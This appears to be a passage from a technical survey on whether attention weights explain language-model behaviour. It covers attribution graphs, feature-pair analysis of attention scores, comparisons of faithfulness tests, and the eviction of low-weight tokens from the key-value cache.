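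*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to image regions, using 1,152 attention features for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads each. It collects these features only from examples that the model answered correctly, which could be a drawback for developers, who often want to explain wrong answers.

### Raising the weight on function words

If average attention determined how well a model uses its context, directing more attention to helpful words should improve performance. Dangal and Shakya tested this with function words and punctuation, which they thought might help a model carry information across a clause. They added a constant of up to 2 to these tokens' attention scores in every head and layer. At the highest setting, average attention to the tokens rose by 16–24%.

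GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama showed no significant improvement. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT improved by 2.82 percentage points at a distance of 15 tokens but got worse by 1.53 points at 40, and the effects roughly cancelled out over all distances. The 3-billion-parameter Llama got worse by up to 5.03 points.

These results are weaker than they look. Each Llama result rests on two runs. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, but mostly looked for benefits at longer distances. The bigger Llama was harmed most when they added just 0.1 to the scores, but the 16–24% rise applies to a setting of 2. All the models are small and were not trained to follow instructions. Changing every head at once could also hide a benefit in a few heads, just as averaging attention hides the useful heads in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments.

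Dangal and Shakya also asked whether models whose average attention falls faster with distance are worse at finding facts. Each test contained four sentences with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three.

| Model | Fall in average attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 89.7% | 58.5% |
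| OPT, 1.3 billion | 81.7% | 84.0% |

They write that the gap between Llama and OPT is the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict. In their figures, however, the less a model's attention fell, the better it did. This proves little, because there are only three models and GPT-2 is much smaller than the others. The results within each model support their conclusion better. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's success rate rose from 36% to 84% while its average attention fell steeply, although this also changed the spacing between the facts.

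### Why a head puts its weight where it does

Even when a weight clearly matters, its value doesn't show why the model assigned it. Anthropic researchers ran into this problem with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model reaches an output. The nodes are mostly features, which are patterns in the model's vectors that researchers extract with an auxiliary network and label by the texts in which they appear. The links show how much one feature contributes to another. To make those contributions simple to calculate, the researchers held the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed.

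Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain that this leaves out why a model attends to one word rather than another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier graph had a strong link from the first "Sally" to the output, which amounts to saying that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but it didn't show why the weight was on that word and not on "visiting".

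Their remedy uses the fact that an attention score is a product of two vectors and a matrix. If the vector at the current position is a sum of features $u_i$ in amounts $a_i$, and the vector at the earlier position is a sum of features $w_j$ in amounts $b_j$, then the score, apart from what the features fail to capture, is

$$s=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\left(u_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,w_j\right)$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. For example, suppose the current position has 2 units of an "aunt" feature and 1 of a "sadness" feature, and the earlier position has 1 unit of "name of an aunt". If the head's matrix gives 1.5 for the first pairing and 0.1 for the second, the score is 3.1, and nearly all of it comes from "aunt" meeting "name of an aunt".

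In the real model, the heads that copied "Sally" responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues checked this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their scores. The model then stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

They also asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found one group of heads that puts weight on "banana" when the stated colour fits and another that does so when it doesn't. They had instead expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries moved their weights and changed the answer from yes to no. A heatmap averaged over both groups might look much the same for yellow and red, although the answers are opposite.

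Luger and colleagues describe an attention weight that the words alone don't explain. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, to the position of "a". The later head tends to link a place to something that doesn't belong with it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so the head distinguishes Zambia from most of them but doesn't respond equally to the rest.

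This kind of analysis also has gaps. It explains a token's score, but the token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which tokens were outscored and why. Some parts of the vectors don't correspond to any feature they extracted. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, heads attended to the answer carrying a "correct answer" feature, but the researchers couldn't fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct.

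A label that fits an attention head on one prompt may not describe what it does on others. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had linked to measuring the length of a line of text. The head also connects the two tokens of years such as 1776 and the parts of long words such as "interpretability". They first thought it handled all years from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each one, they found no large attention weights after 1986.

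### One route or the whole model

Kamath and colleagues had to change 3–10% of the model's heads to stop it copying "Sally". When they held the weights of all the other heads fixed, they had to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, heads in later layers start attending to it and compensate. A head can therefore carry information to the output on an ordinary run even if disabling it would not change the output.

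Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a head's importance. In the banana example, scaling one head's output was enough to change the answer. This shows what the head can do when researchers amplify it, but not that the model normally depends on it alone.

Claims about routes and claims about reliance need different tests, and a test that finds no change leaves different possibilities open.

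| Claim | Test | If nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| "By" takes information directly from "Music" in certain layers | Block that pair of positions in those layers | The information may have arrived earlier or through another position |
| The model needs a group of heads to find facts | Disable them, and compare with other heads from the same layers | Other heads may have taken over |
| A head puts weight on "Sally" because it is an aunt's name | Suppress that feature in the head's keys | Another feature may be enough to produce the weight |
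| The answer relies on a sentence in the prompt | Remove the sentence from every layer and head | Another sentence, or knowledge from training, may supply the same answer |

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) deals with the last of these possibilities. If a prompt contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", a model asked for France's capital may well put a large weight on that sentence, even though it would give the same answer without it. The weight can correctly describe how information moved through the model even when the answer doesn't rely on the sentence.

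### How other methods score on removal tests

Methods that don't use raw attention weights can also be used to estimate which parts of a prompt an answer relied on. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compared several of them on questions that take more than one step to answer. They replaced the sentences of a prompt one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded how quickly the probability of the original response fell. Each method's result is the area under the resulting probability curve, so lower is better.

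Their attribution graphs, unlike Anthropic's, have tokens or sentences as nodes. The graphs account for the prompt's indirect effects on the answer through the model's written reasoning. Suppose 0.6 of the attribution for the final answer goes to a sentence the model wrote earlier and 0.4 to sentence B of the prompt, and the model based that earlier sentence entirely on sentence A. A method that counts only direct effects would assign A zero, while tracing the effects back through the model's own text assigns 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B.

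| Method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, traced | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Blank out a sentence, measure the response's probability | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Blank out a sentence, measure all next-token probabilities | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
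| Substitute plausible words, measure the change | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.233 |

Multiplying the gradient scores by attention, summed over all heads and layers, made almost no difference. The methods that change the text and measure the result did much better. Two of them have an advantage because they blank out sentences the same way the test does. But substituting plausible words also beat the gradient methods, so this advantage can't explain the whole gap. Tracing helped in every row, though it sets negative effects to zero, so it can't show that a sentence made the response less likely.

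Another family of methods passes the output's score back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed to it. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used one of these, AttnLRP, to study 60 mistakes by language models. Masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to change the wrong prediction, compared with about 2.0 for a closely related method.

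That number can't be compared with the areas in the table, because the tasks and the ways of removing text differ. Mistakes that depend on one or two tokens are also an easier test. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared its own method with average attention, rollout, gradients and others on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All the competing methods did much worse on film reviews, where many words express the sentiment, than on tasks where a few words matter.

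Faithfulness scores can also depend on features of a method unrelated to its accuracy. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that methods differ in how large their attribution scores are and how many tokens get one. For instance, if a test kept each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, it would keep more of the text for a method with generally higher scores, and that method might look better for that reason alone.

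Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B to handle missing tokens, so removal tests suit it better than they suit ordinary models. They also built it to show which concepts it uses. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Their approach can't explain models already trained in the ordinary way.

### Discarding tokens that get little weight

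Engineers already assume that a token with little attention weight is unimportant when they shrink the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and can take up a lot of memory for a long document. Methods such as H2O and SnapKV add up the attention each token has received and discard the keys and values of the tokens with the lowest totals.

The assumption that low-weight tokens matter little is safer here than in most readings of a heatmap. Deleting a token with a weight of 0.01 changes a head's output by only about 1% of the distance between the token's value and the head's weighted average. Unless that value is extremely far from the average, the token can't have much effect through that head at that moment. Methods that delete low-weight tokens don't need the converse claim, that tokens with large weights are important for their content. For example, keeping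 an attention sink may help because deleting it would shift its weight to other tokens.

The risk is that a token's past weight may not predict its future weight. If a contract mentions a deadline on page 2 and nothing on the next 50 pages refers to it, the deadline may receive little attention and have its key and value discarded. When the user later asks about the deadline, a retrieval head that would have put nearly all its weight there can no longer attend to it.

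Dangal and Shakya raise a different objection, that a token's value may lie in what the model has computed at its position and not in how much attention it later gets. They didn't test any method of discarding tokens, and their objection doesn't apply to a token that gets no weight at all from any head from then on. Such a token is safe to delete, because later positions can use what the model has computed there only by giving it some weight. A total over all heads can still mislead, because one head's large weight may make little difference to a sum that includes hundreds of small ones.

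Wu and colleagues argue that some ways of shortening the cache lose facts because they interfere with retrieval heads. Their example, the method of Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so a retrieval head can't find a fact that lay in between. This method chooses tokens by position, so its failure isn't evidence against choosing them by attention weight. But it shows that a test of any method of shortening the cache has to include questions about small details far back in the text.

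A more selective approach, which Bayram describes, keeps the full text in memory for retrieval heads and only part of it for the rest. Engineers then don't have to guess which tokens will matter for a later question, but the approach depends on identifying the right heads. Since Bayram's two detectors shared only 22% of their retrieval heads in Qwen, engineers would need to test the model's answers with the reduced memory before relying on either detector's list.
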